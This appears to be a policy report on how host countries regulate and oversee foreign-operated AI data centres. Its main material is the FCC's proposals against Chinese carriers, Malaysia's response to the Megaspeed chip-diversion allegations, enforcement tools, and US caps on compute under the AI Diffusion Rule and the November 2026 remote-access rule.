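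In spring 2026 the FCC voted to advance a proposal aimed at China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech* reported that it could stop them from running data centres in the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority for Covered List* (2026) explains that the proposal would work indirectly, by barring American carriers from connecting their networks to companies on the FCC's list of security risks or to carriers under a foreign adversary's control. The ban would include data centres that those companies operate. The FCC would also take away their automatic permission to provide telecoms services within the country.

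A ban on connections would let a data centre stay open but make it much less useful. The effect on an AI cluster would depend on what the cluster is used for. Serving users requires constant traffic with outside networks, whereas a training run mostly moves data between chips on the same site. A Chinese operator might therefore continue to train models in a data centre that had lost its direct links to American networks, as long as it found another way to bring data in and take results out.

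The ban on connections had not become a rule by 22 November; the FCC was still considering measures on connections and data centres, according to *Mâu thuẫn Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On 19 November the FCC had voted to bar the three Chinese companies from direct access to American phone numbers. That decision does not affect data centres, and *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026) describes it as part of a campaign against robocalls and Chinese espionage.

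### India: an open door with a tax incentive

A country that is open to foreign investment may still check the owner's nationality. India lets foreign companies own all of a data centre business without prior approval, but since 2020 it has required investors from countries that share a land border with it, including China, to get the government's permission.

India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax exemption until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from data centres in India. They must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, but the company that runs the data centre can belong to the same group as the cloud company. The reseller gives India a local company to tax and to summon to court, but it does not give anyone in India administrator access to the machines.

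The exemption's effect on investment is hard to judge. Google announced a $15 billion AI project in Andhra Pradesh in October 2025, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion of investment in India that December. Both decisions came before the budget, so cheap land, a large market or the hope of later incentives must explain them.

| Design | Ownership | Operation | Remote access | Whom it binds | Status, late November 2026 |
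|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Foreign limits, lifted in pilot zones | Licence required | Through the licence-holder and data law | Companies selling services to others | In force |
| France, SecNumCloud | At most 24% for one non-EU owner, 39% for all | Conditions for the label | Restricted | Mainly suppliers of sensitive public work | In force |
| EU draft Act | Restricted at levels 3 and 4 | Conditions at every level | Tighter from level 2 | Suppliers to public bodies, perhaps some private users later | Under negotiation |
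| United States | Review of acquisitions | No general licence | Case by case | Public and private sites | Reviews in force; FCC plan pending |
| India | Approval for investors from bordering countries | Reseller needed for Indian customers | No special rule | Foreign investors and companies claiming the exemption | In force |

### What a host can gain from restriction

Governments most often justify restrictions on foreign companies by citing the legal demands that other countries can place on them. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49 percent, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. India does not recognise those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Microsoft is an American company that was applying European rules, so a ban on European operators would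 not have prevented the suspension. A local operator with no business in Europe would have had less reason to comply with the sanctions, though it could have faced the same problem if it depended on Microsoft's software.

Restrictions can also make espionage harder, since an independent local operator has no foreign parent with a routine right to log in. The benefit disappears if the local company has worse security, because a foreign intelligence service could then break in without the parent's help. Limiting who can log in is more useful against espionage than limiting who owns the shares.

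A broader argument concerns dependence on foreign companies. According to the European Commission, three foreign companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the issue, said of these systems that "someone else can switch it off". The market figures show how much a cut-off would hurt but not how likely it is, and a foreign company that disconnected European customers would lose a great deal of income and trust.

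The Commission argues that earlier legal safeguards did too little to reduce this dependence. It found that stricter enforcement of data protection law "produced compliance solutions rather than concrete changes". A purchasing rule could do more because it gives local companies customers, though some customers are already moving without one. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* cites a finding by the consultancy Gartner that a fifth of European workloads are shifting to local clouds.

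Restricting foreign companies can also strengthen a host's bargaining position if they badly want to enter. Amazon and Microsoft accepted local operators in China because they wanted access to its very large market. A small country that made the same demand might lose the cluster to a neighbour, unless the two countries had agreed on common terms, as the Finnish experts advised.

### What exclusion costs, and who produced the figures

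A host country loses little by excluding a foreign operator if a capable local company can build the same cluster at the same time. Otherwise, the host loses capacity or has to wait for it. Delay is expensive, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues showed with their model, though the operator would bear much of that loss.

American chip rules can lengthen the delay. If Malaysia excluded American operators, the local companies replacing them would not share the Americans' exemption from the November 2026 licence requirement. Malaysia would reduce an American company's power over the cluster but give the American government more say over the cluster's chips.

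The largest published cost estimate, €115 billion over ten years, is for the EU's draft Act. It comes from a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, and is about six times the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, paid for the study. According to ITPro, 69 percent of the estimated impact comes from redesigning software and rewriting code.

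Up to €80 billion of the total comes from effects on private companies. Much of this depends on extending the rules beyond public purchasing, which the Commission's draft permits but does not do. Without the private-sector costs, the estimate would fall to about €35 billion, still roughly twice the Commission's figure. The cost of the version in Parliament's draft report would be between €35 billion and the full estimate, since the rules would apply only to companies' critical computing activities.

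The Commission has its own interest in showing that its law is affordable. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) concludes that benefits would exceed costs, and that most costs would be one-time while several benefits would recur. The Commission expects savings from shared purchasing, open-source software and a single audit valid across the EU. These are forecasts too, and shared purchasing could produce its savings without any restriction on foreign companies.

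A US case comes closer to a measured cost, though it involved equipment rather than operators. The United States told smaller telecoms carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and the FCC approved claims of about $4.98 billion for removing and replacing it. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion and did not authorise the rest until December 2024. This suggests that removing a foreign supplier's equipment after installation is expensive and slow, but it does not show how much AI compute would cost without foreign operators.

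China has restricted foreign clouds for years, but the effect of those restrictions on price or capacity is hard to isolate. American export controls have also limited China's access to chips over much of that time, and its large domestic cloud companies had advantages that few other hosts can reproduce. For AI clusters, the available figures on excluding foreign operators are therefore mostly forecasts from parties with a stake in the outcome.

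Companies affected by the FCC's proposal have made similar claims with little measurement to support them. China Unicom objected that a ban on connections would endanger essential global communication (Miller, *China Unicom Opposes FCC Proposal on Chinese Telecom Interconnection*, 2026). The telecoms trade publication Capacity predicts more complicated routing and higher compliance costs but gives no amount (*FCC eyes curbs on Chinese operators’ data centres and interconnection rights*, 2026).

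Retaliation is easier to document. In August 2026, China answered earlier American restrictions by tightening export controls on drones and sanctioning several American companies, according to Tiền Phong. After the vote on phone numbers in November, its commerce ministry promised to take necessary measures to protect China's interests. A host deciding whether to exclude an operator should therefore consider the risk to its own exporters, since the operator's home state may retaliate against an unrelated industry.

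### Whether a local operator gives real control

A local company that licenses foreign technology may operate independently or only in name. That depends on what it could do if the foreign company stopped helping or if the two companies received conflicting orders.

Sinnet owns the equipment it bought from Amazon in Beijing, holds the licence and runs the service. Chinese officials who want a customer's files can demand them from Sinnet under Chinese law. If the US government ordered Amazon to withdraw, Amazon could refuse further updates and support, but Sinnet would keep the machines. China has therefore gained considerable control over the site and its data, but much less over the technology, because Amazon still develops the software.

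The French arrangement has a similar strength and weakness. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France and obtained the SecNumCloud label in December 2025. Its staff operate the service and check Google's updates before installing them, which makes it difficult for Google to enter the system on its own or carry out an American order. If Google had to stop supplying updates, the service could continue for a time, but S3NS could fix newly discovered security flaws only if it had the source code and engineers who understood it well.

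Under the EU's draft criteria, a provider using foreign software at levels 2 and 3 must have the security-relevant parts audited and keep a plan for replacing the software if the supplier fails or a foreign state intervenes. At level 4, foreigners may have no control over the software's development. The Commission forecasts that licensed foreign technology would be acceptable for about 99 percent of state data. This is a reasonable compromise if the replacement plans would work, but an auditor may struggle to establish that by reading documents.

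A host government has much less control over a compute cluster when the local subsidiary's foreign parent keeps the passwords, but that subsidiary would still satisfy a rule that requires only a local company.

AI clusters may suit independent local operators better than general commercial clouds do. Amazon's cloud offers hundreds of services, many of which customers cannot easily get elsewhere. A cluster that trains models for a few developers mainly needs software to assign chips to jobs, and free programs such as Slurm and Kubernetes can do this. A skilled company in H could run the cluster without licensing a cloud platform from the company based in A. Finding people who can keep 100,000 chips working together would probably be harder than finding the software.

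Even a level 4 service would still depend on its chip supplier. The EU's criteria don't cover hardware, so the service could use American chips, which would remain subject to American export law. The criteria do cover software, and Nvidia's chips need drivers that Nvidia develops. Read literally, the level 4 rule against foreign control of software could prohibit these drivers even though the chips are allowed. The Commission would have to resolve this before anyone could offer AI computing at that level.

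A host could test a local operator before granting a full licence. It could cut off the foreign company's access for a month while customers' jobs continued, and require the local staff to add a customer, replace failed machines and install an update. If the staff could not do this, the host would know that the operator was only a reseller. Passing the test would show that the cluster could keep running through a short dispute, but would reveal little about how the operator would cope after a year without the foreign company's updates.

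## What a host can see and enforce once a cluster is running

An entry licence records who the operator was and what it promised when the site opened. Afterwards, operators add and remove chips, tenants sublet their space, and new customers log in from abroad. A host can follow these changes through customs records, electricity data, a register of operators, checks on customers and site inspections. If it finds something wrong, it can suspend a permit or cut the power. In November 2026, Malaysia found that it could learn little from the tools it had, as American suspicions grew that companies there were passing restricted Nvidia chips to China.

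### Malaysia and Megaspeed, 2025 to 2026

Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed International, rents space in other companies' data centres and installs its own servers there. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* reports that American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* cites trade records, first reported by the New York Times, of more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. The shipments contained Nvidia technology that American law bars from export to China, but Malaysia required no permit to import it.

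AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) reports that Malaysian police opened an inquiry in April 2025 into American allegations that smugglers were moving chips through the country. That June, the trade ministry was looking into separate reports that a Chinese company had trained language models on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. The ministry said AI chips were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export control law, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025).

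The ministry closed part of this gap in July 2025, when it began requiring companies to get a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. Companies still need no permit to import the chips or use them there. The Sun Malaysia's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* reported an investment bank's view that the change would have "zero impact" on data centres. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* wrongly dates these controls to July 2026. The ministry and The Jakarta Post's version of the same article both give July 2025.

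On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry had seen no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law and had not opened an investigation. Two days later he announced that data centres would have to disclose their location, operator, largest cloud customers, electricity use and imports of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. At the time, 55 of the country's 117 approved data centre projects were running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, he also acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad.

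On 13 November Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026) reports that the next day the home minister would not say whether police had found any evidence in their inquiry, which was by then 19 months old. It is unclear how much the police had told the trade ministry.

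The American rule on remote access came days later. On 18 November, Johari said that Malaysian operators should comply with it (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The United States then added seven companies to its Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to buy American technology such as advanced chips. The seven included Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and a second Malaysian company, MSFusion.

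Malaysia advised its data centres to stop serving these companies, although Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* presented the advice as an order. The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* quotes the ministry's statement of 24 November, which said that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (Mida) would send operators a notice "advising them not to host" the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. The ministry threatened action against anyone who broke the law, but it cited no law that makes serving the companies an offence. Johari was still urging operators to avoid them on 30 November, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* on the technology site Lowyat.NET.

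A separate announcement may have added to the confusion. Also on 30 November, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Johari's deputy told parliament that the government had directed operators with advanced chips to follow the American rule. "Directed" is a stronger word, but the direction concerned the rule, not the seven companies. It is also hard to reconcile with the ministry's statement two weeks earlier that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

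Meanwhile Johari had narrowed the disclosure plan. In a written reply to a Malaysian newspaper, he said operators would have to declare only GPUs under American export controls. A cluster of less powerful chips, or of chips designed in China, could therefore stay off the register. Malaysia would learn about the computing power that concerns the US government, which may be much less than all the AI compute in the country. The Digital Ministry expects to bring the data centre bill to parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

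### Seven tools and their limits

The speeds in this table are rough estimates, and they assume that the law already gives the government each power.

| Tool | What the host learns or can do | What it misses | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import and customs records | Who brought in which goods, and when | Where undeclared chips went later | Days for a search, months for an old trail |
| Electricity data | Whether a site is busy, and its rough size | The number and type of chips | Hours |
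| Register of operators | Who answers for a site | Tenants, lenders and users | As current as the last filing |
| Customer checks | Who rents the machines | The customers' own customers | Weeks |
| Site inspection | Which machines are there that day | Who is using them from abroad | Days |
| Permit suspension | Stops the activity that the permit covers | Activities that need no permit | Weeks, or longer with an appeal |
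| Power cut-off | Stops the whole site | Cannot pick out one customer | Minutes, or days with backup generators |

### Chips that arrive and chips that leave

On 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer, which had received the rack as a sample in late 2025. The Rakyat Post adds that Malaysia has no specific law against re-exporting chips, but the ministry's account of the July 2025 permits contradicts this. If the rack left through Malaysia, its exporter needed a permit.

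Malaysia had no way to notice the chips leaving. Customs officers can look up a declared import, but a smuggler who labels a rack as ordinary computer parts leaves no record of chips going out. Lying to customs about such goods is a serious offence in Malaysia, but the law helps only after someone has opened the crate. In this case, the chips were traced from a machine in Shanghai back through the manufacturer's sales records. Johari has since asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers.

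A site inspection can fill part of the gap if the inspector has a list of serial numbers. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing, a random check of *n* serial numbers has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* of finding at least one missing chip. Suppose country H had the serial numbers of 100,000 chips in its cluster and smugglers had taken 1 percent of them. Checking 300 numbers would give the inspector a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft. If the smugglers had taken only a single 72-chip rack, the inspector would need to check more than 4,000 for the same chance. The operator could supply all the numbers from its management software in minutes, but H would then be trusting the company it was inspecting.

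Malaysia's visits to Speedmatrix's sites are hard to evaluate because the ministry has not said what its officers checked. In December 2025 Megaspeed said that inspections by the ministry, Nvidia and the US Bureau of Industry and Security had found no illicit transfers. The ministry replied in November 2026 that such visits were routine and did not clear anyone. Tom's Hardware notes that Johari did not say whether the new law would require serial numbers or inspections. Without them, the register would contain the operators' own import figures and little information to check those figures against.

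Even a perfect inventory of chips would not show who was using them remotely. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor, the state next to Singapore, on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. If so, an inspector could have found every chip in its place while Alibaba's engineers used them from China.

### Why the electricity meter cannot count chips

A data centre can hide its customers more easily than its electricity use, but a government can't work out the number of chips from a meter reading alone. It also needs to know which chips are installed, since Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and the H100 at 700, and how much power they draw at work, since both may draw less than their rating. It also needs the share of power that goes to other hardware and cooling, which differs from site to site.

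Speedmatrix, for example, leased 18 megawatts of capacity from the data centre company DayOne, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, which cites unnamed sources who spoke to Bloomberg. By Epoch AI's multipliers, 18 megawatts could supply about 14,000 H100s if the figure excludes cooling, or about 8,000 B200s if it includes 20 percent for building losses. The B200 cluster would be more powerful, because each B200 does more than twice the work of an H100. Ordinary servers with no AI chips could use the same power. Malaysia's second finance minister noted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that the country's data centres also provide general cloud services.

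The capacity that an operator reserves is an even poorer guide. Malaysia's 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. The newspaper's *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry estimates that put the country's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about a seventeenth as much. Most of the difference is probably sites that companies have yet to build or fill. The government plans to charge operators for all the power they reserve, even if they don't use it, which should bring the two figures closer together.

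Electricity data can still reveal a large mismatch between the chips an operator has imported and the chips it is running. An operator that imported 10,000 B200s should see its peak demand rise by around 20 megawatts once they are running. If the site still drew 2 megawatts six months later, the government would have good reason to visit, although the chips might just be waiting for a hall to be finished, which can take a long time. Small thefts would not show up in the data. One 72-chip rack uses something like 140 kilowatts, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the demand of the cluster in H, so ordinary changes in workload would hide its absence.

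### Why the ministry did not know who the customers were

In late November Johari's ministry still had no details about operators' customers in China. Operators had never had to provide that information. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research in Malaysia, told the newspaper that confidentiality agreements bind most operators and that colocation companies may know little about who ultimately uses the machines in their buildings.

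The Johor case shows why a host may not know who is using a cluster. The data centre belongs to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. Its power company says it provides customers with space, power, cooling and connectivity, and called reports that its data centres had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". YTL would know Speedmatrix as a tenant. Speedmatrix would know who rented its chips, reportedly Alibaba, and only Alibaba would know which of its teams or clients were using them. A ministry that questioned YTL would therefore learn almost nothing about the users, even if YTL answered honestly.

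Industry insiders estimated that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts served the Chinese market, but the ministry could not check the estimate against customer names. Nvidia probably knew more, because it requires its cloud partners to supply some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business below 49 percent of their services. The American rule may push operators to ask customers more questions, because it can also cover computing power that reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

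Malaysia's planned register would help if the law defines "operator" carefully. It is supposed to cover operators and hyperscale customers, meaning the largest cloud companies. Speedmatrix was not a hyperscaler, and it ran its own chips in buildings owned by others. If "operator" means the company that manages the building, a tenant like Speedmatrix might not have to register. Tan's priority is a confidential reporting channel that lets operators identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. That would deal with the contracts, but a landlord still couldn't report a company it doesn't know about.

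A register of companies may also miss lenders, though it has some modest uses. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as security. Because Apex was a lender, a list of shareholders or customers might have left it out. Malaysian records did correct the American blacklist, which put three companies under Malaysia. The investment authority found that one of them, the Indonesian company PT Megaspeed International, neither ran nor rented a data centre in Malaysia.

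### How Finland stopped work at two Google sites

Landlords acted against Megaspeed before the Malaysian government did. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that it had given another company 68.4 megawatts of capacity once meant for Megaspeed. In late November DayOne told its own lenders that it would end Speedmatrix's lease within 90 days, according to Bloomberg's sources. Both landlords had American financial interests to protect. US banks that lent to Bridge tightened their loan terms, and DayOne hopes to sell shares in the United States. A host country can't count on landlords having such interests, and a company that owns its building has no landlord who could end its lease.

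A host country can enforce permit law directly against foreign companies, as Finland did when it halted Google's work at Muhos and Kajaani in autumn 2026. UNN's *Google was ordered to halt the construction of data centers in Finland*, citing the Guardian, reports that Google's local company, Tuike Finland, had felled 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and just under 200 at Kajaani before environmental assessments were finished.

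The Finnish Supervisory Agency asked the company and the two municipalities for information on 18 September. On 6 October it formally asked Tuike to stop felling, digging, blasting and road building at once, and by 23 October at the latest, until the assessments were complete. The agency described this in its statement as a request under the law on environmental assessments (Lupa- ja valvontavirasto, 2026), though many news reports called it an order. If Tuike ignored the request, the agency would consider compulsory measures, backed if necessary by a conditional fine, which a company pays only if it fails to comply.

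Google gave way without being fined. Helsinki Times' *Google ordered to halt data centre works in Finland over environmental concerns* reported that the company admitted it had not met its own standards and said it would comply. The process took 18 days from the first questions to the request. The agency did not have to establish who would use the data centres or what chips they would contain, and the loss of 500 hectares of forest was impossible to hide. The interruption probably did Google little harm, since MTV Uutiset's *Pieni lipsahdus käynyt* reported that work might resume within a few months.

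Permit law still applies after construction ends, but using it to stop a running cluster would be harder. The same agency granted a data centre in the Finnish city of Lahti an environmental permit for its backup generators and fuel storage the day before it wrote to Google's company. Suspending such a permit would leave the cluster running on grid power without backup, which many business customers would not accept for long. However, the government would need a real environmental reason. If H suspended a generator permit because it disliked one of the operator's customers, the operator could argue in court that the environmental reason was a pretext.

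### Switching off a cluster that others depend on

Cutting the power is the most forceful tool a host has, but it is hard to use against only one customer. Suppose the developer from B is breaking H's law. If the developer's machines fill a hall that has its own power supply, the local property company could switch off that hall alone. But the company from A could first use the control plane to move the developer's work to other halls. To be sure of stopping that work, the government would have to cut off the whole cluster.

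The harm depends on what the cluster does. A training run loses the work done since its last saved copy, often no more than a few hours' worth, and can resume from that copy when the power returns, so the public might not notice. If the cluster is running finished models that help hospitals read scans or banks detect fraud, the outage immediately harms people in H who had nothing to do with the dispute.

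In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline, including identity checks and postal banking, and full recovery took weeks. No government would choose to cause that much disruption to discipline an operator, and the operator would know it. A company that expected trouble with its host might even have a reason to offer hospitals and ministries cheap computing power, because their reliance on the cluster would make the host more reluctant to shut it down.

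National averages can understate the harm a shutdown would do. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, considered a worst case in which data centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. It estimated that this would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. Most of an economy can carry on while some of its data centres are closed, but a hospital that loses its records for a day is in serious difficulty.

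A government also needs to know who depends on a site before it can judge how much harm closing it would do. Malaysia's government may not know this. According to Malaysiakini's Chinese-language edition, digital minister Gobind Singh Deo pointed out in November that if a flood damaged a data centre, no rule would require the operator to tell anyone. He wants operators to report failures and say which sectors they could affect. The European Union has gone further for finance. Since January 2025, banks there have had to keep a register of their technology suppliers and a plan for leaving those that support critical work.

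With such records, a host could make a cut-off more usable by requiring hospitals and ministries to keep a tested standby at another operator's site, and by giving them a few days' notice to move before it cut the power. The standby would cost money every year, and a few days might be long enough for the offending customer to copy its model abroad. Gobind has also raised the possibility of letting data centre companies build their own power supply, which would relieve the grid but make a cut-off slower.

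In most disputes, a host would do better to threaten an operator's growth. It could refuse new grid capacity, hold up the permit for the next hall or fine the company for each day of delay, all without interrupting existing services. Malaysia is well placed to do this because 62 of its 117 approved projects were not yet running in November 2026. The threat would be much weaker against an operator that had already built everything it wanted.

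## Caps on foreign-operated compute and how they are counted

A host that would struggle to switch off a large cluster could instead keep it from growing so large by capping how much computing power foreign companies may own, run or rent in the country. Few hosts have done so. Most numerical caps on foreign AI compute come from the United States, as the supplier state, or from Nvidia. These caps are mainly meant to keep chips in America or away from Chinese companies, and they do little to stop a host from depending on one foreign operator.

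### What caps limit, and who sets them

| What the cap limits | Example | Set by | Unit | Status, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator's share of its own fleet abroad | At most 25% outside listed allies | United States | TPP of the chips a company owns | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Total compute in a host | 790 million TPP per country | United States | TPP of licensed shipments | Never enforced, now rescinded |
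| Compute rented to certain customers | Licence needed above 12 million TPP | United States | TPP that customers can use | In force |
| Certain customers' share of a cloud company's business | At most 49% Chinese | Nvidia | Services or revenue | Reported, not confirmed |
| Number of buyers | A list of approved Asian customers | Nvidia | Companies | Reported |
| New data centre capacity | About 80 megawatts, awarded in 2023 | Singapore | Megawatts | Awarded; later rounds followed |

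Singapore is a rare example of a host country that set its own cap. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the land and electricity they used, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four applicants. The limit applied to both local and foreign companies, and foreign companies won all of the new capacity. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), China banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres in late 2025, which amounts to a cap of zero on those chips at those sites.

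Ownership limits, such as those in France's SecNumCloud label, restrict who may own a cloud provider but not how many chips it may run.

None of these caps would stop one foreign company from running all the AI compute in a small country. To prevent that, a host country would have to limit each operator's share of the national total, which requires knowing that total. Malaysia's planned register would not provide it, because the register will cover only chips under American export controls.

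### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The most detailed caps on compute abroad never bound anyone in practice. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Companies could send advanced chips to 18 close allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan and Germany, with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. All other countries, including India, Malaysia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced limits on the quantity of advanced chips they could receive.

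Each country in this middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Chips that BIS licensed for the country from 1 January 2025 counted against it. The White House said at the time that a country could double its allocation by signing an agreement with the United States. A customer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count against the allocation. Thirty customers could therefore have imported as much as the whole national allocation without using any of it.

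An operator could also apply to BIS for approval as a trusted company. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists some of the conditions, which included security standards for data, staff and supply chains. The applicant had to be the company that owned the chips. If other companies owned or guarded the building and the applicant could not vouch for their part itself, it had to name them, and BIS could ask them for written assurances. In the invented case of country H, the company from A would therefore have applied and named the local property company in its paperwork.

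Approved companies from the United States and the listed allies could build in most of the world without a licence for each shipment, within limits on where they placed their AI computing power. American companies had to keep at least 50 percent of it in the United States. All approved companies could place at most 25 percent outside the United States and the listed allies, and less than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US trade regulations, the 25 percent limit counted the combined total processing performance of advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. An approved company also had to give the Bureau of Industry and Security 60 days' notice before it built in a new country.

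Companies from the middle group could get a narrower approval, with a separate allocation for each country where they operated. The White House said each allocation could be up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the ordinary allocation for a whole country.

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, which left exporters unsure in the meantime what still applied. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), a note on a trade-law site, describes June 2026 guidance on this question. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China still needed a licence anywhere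 outside the United States, because that requirement was older than the rule.

Individual licences still set numerical limits. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each chip counts as 54,000 TPP, so each company's quota was more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule had allocated to an entire country.

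### What the limits meant for a fleet of one million chips

Suppose an approved American operator owned 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, all of them advanced enough to count.

| Location | Limit | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| The 18 listed allies together | No separate limit | At most 500,000 |
| All other hosts together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
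| Any one of those other hosts | Less than 7% | Fewer than 70,000 |

To use the full 25 percent, an operator would have needed at least four hosts outside the listed allies. Three hosts could have held fewer than 210,000 H100-equivalents in total, while four could have held the full 250,000 at 62,500 each. The minimum is four for a fleet of any size, since 25 divided by 7 is about 3.6. The rule limited how much an operator could depend on any one of these hosts, but it also gave the operator a reason to spread its chips over more of them and staff and guard a separate site in each.

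The cluster that the company from A operates in H has the computing power of 100,000 H100s. If H were not on the list of allies, the cluster would count as 10 percent of the company's fleet, above the 7 percent cap, and the company would have had to leave out the equivalent of more than 30,000 H100s. Only an operator with over 1.43 million H100-equivalents could have installed the whole cluster. Without approval, the company would have needed licences for twice H's national allocation.

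Percentage limits also rise as an operator's fleet grows. An operator that expanded to five million H100-equivalents could have put almost 350,000 in H, as long as half its fleet stayed in the United States. The rule linked growth abroad to growth at home but set no fixed limit on the size of a foreign-run cluster.

The national allocation did not limit foreign-operated compute either, because BIS counted approved companies' chips separately. If three approved American operators, each with a million H100-equivalents, had all built in H, they could have installed nearly 210,000 there. Companies without approval could have installed another 50,000 under H's own allocation. American companies would then have run four-fifths of the total of about 260,000. The rule would therefore have given little help to a government worried about foreign control, even though it appeared to cap the country's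 compute at 50,000 chips.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

The replacement, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), limits the computing power that data centres outside the United States can supply to certain customers without a licence. It has no limits on fleets or countries. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries, and BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the rule would stop such rentals from circumventing existing controls.

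A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre exceeds, or will exceed, the 12 million TPP threshold for restricted companies, meaning those from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides these applications case by case. Katten contrasts this with direct sales to Chinese companies, which BIS presumes it will refuse except for some less powerful chips.

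National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold of 12 million TPP at 758 H100s, but only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. Five racks of 72 B200s each would exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed a single customer more than twice the threshold each year as a small order.

This is a low threshold, though a company could still train a capable model beneath it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That much chip time would take about five months on 757 H100s. Matching the best models of 2026 would require far more, so the threshold probably restricts the leading Chinese companies more than small ones.

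A customer's chips in different buildings count together toward the limit if a network lets the sites share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single system. Whether computing power counts can also depend on whom the operator's direct customer serves. For example, it can count if a developer from Singapore rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, or provides a model to one.

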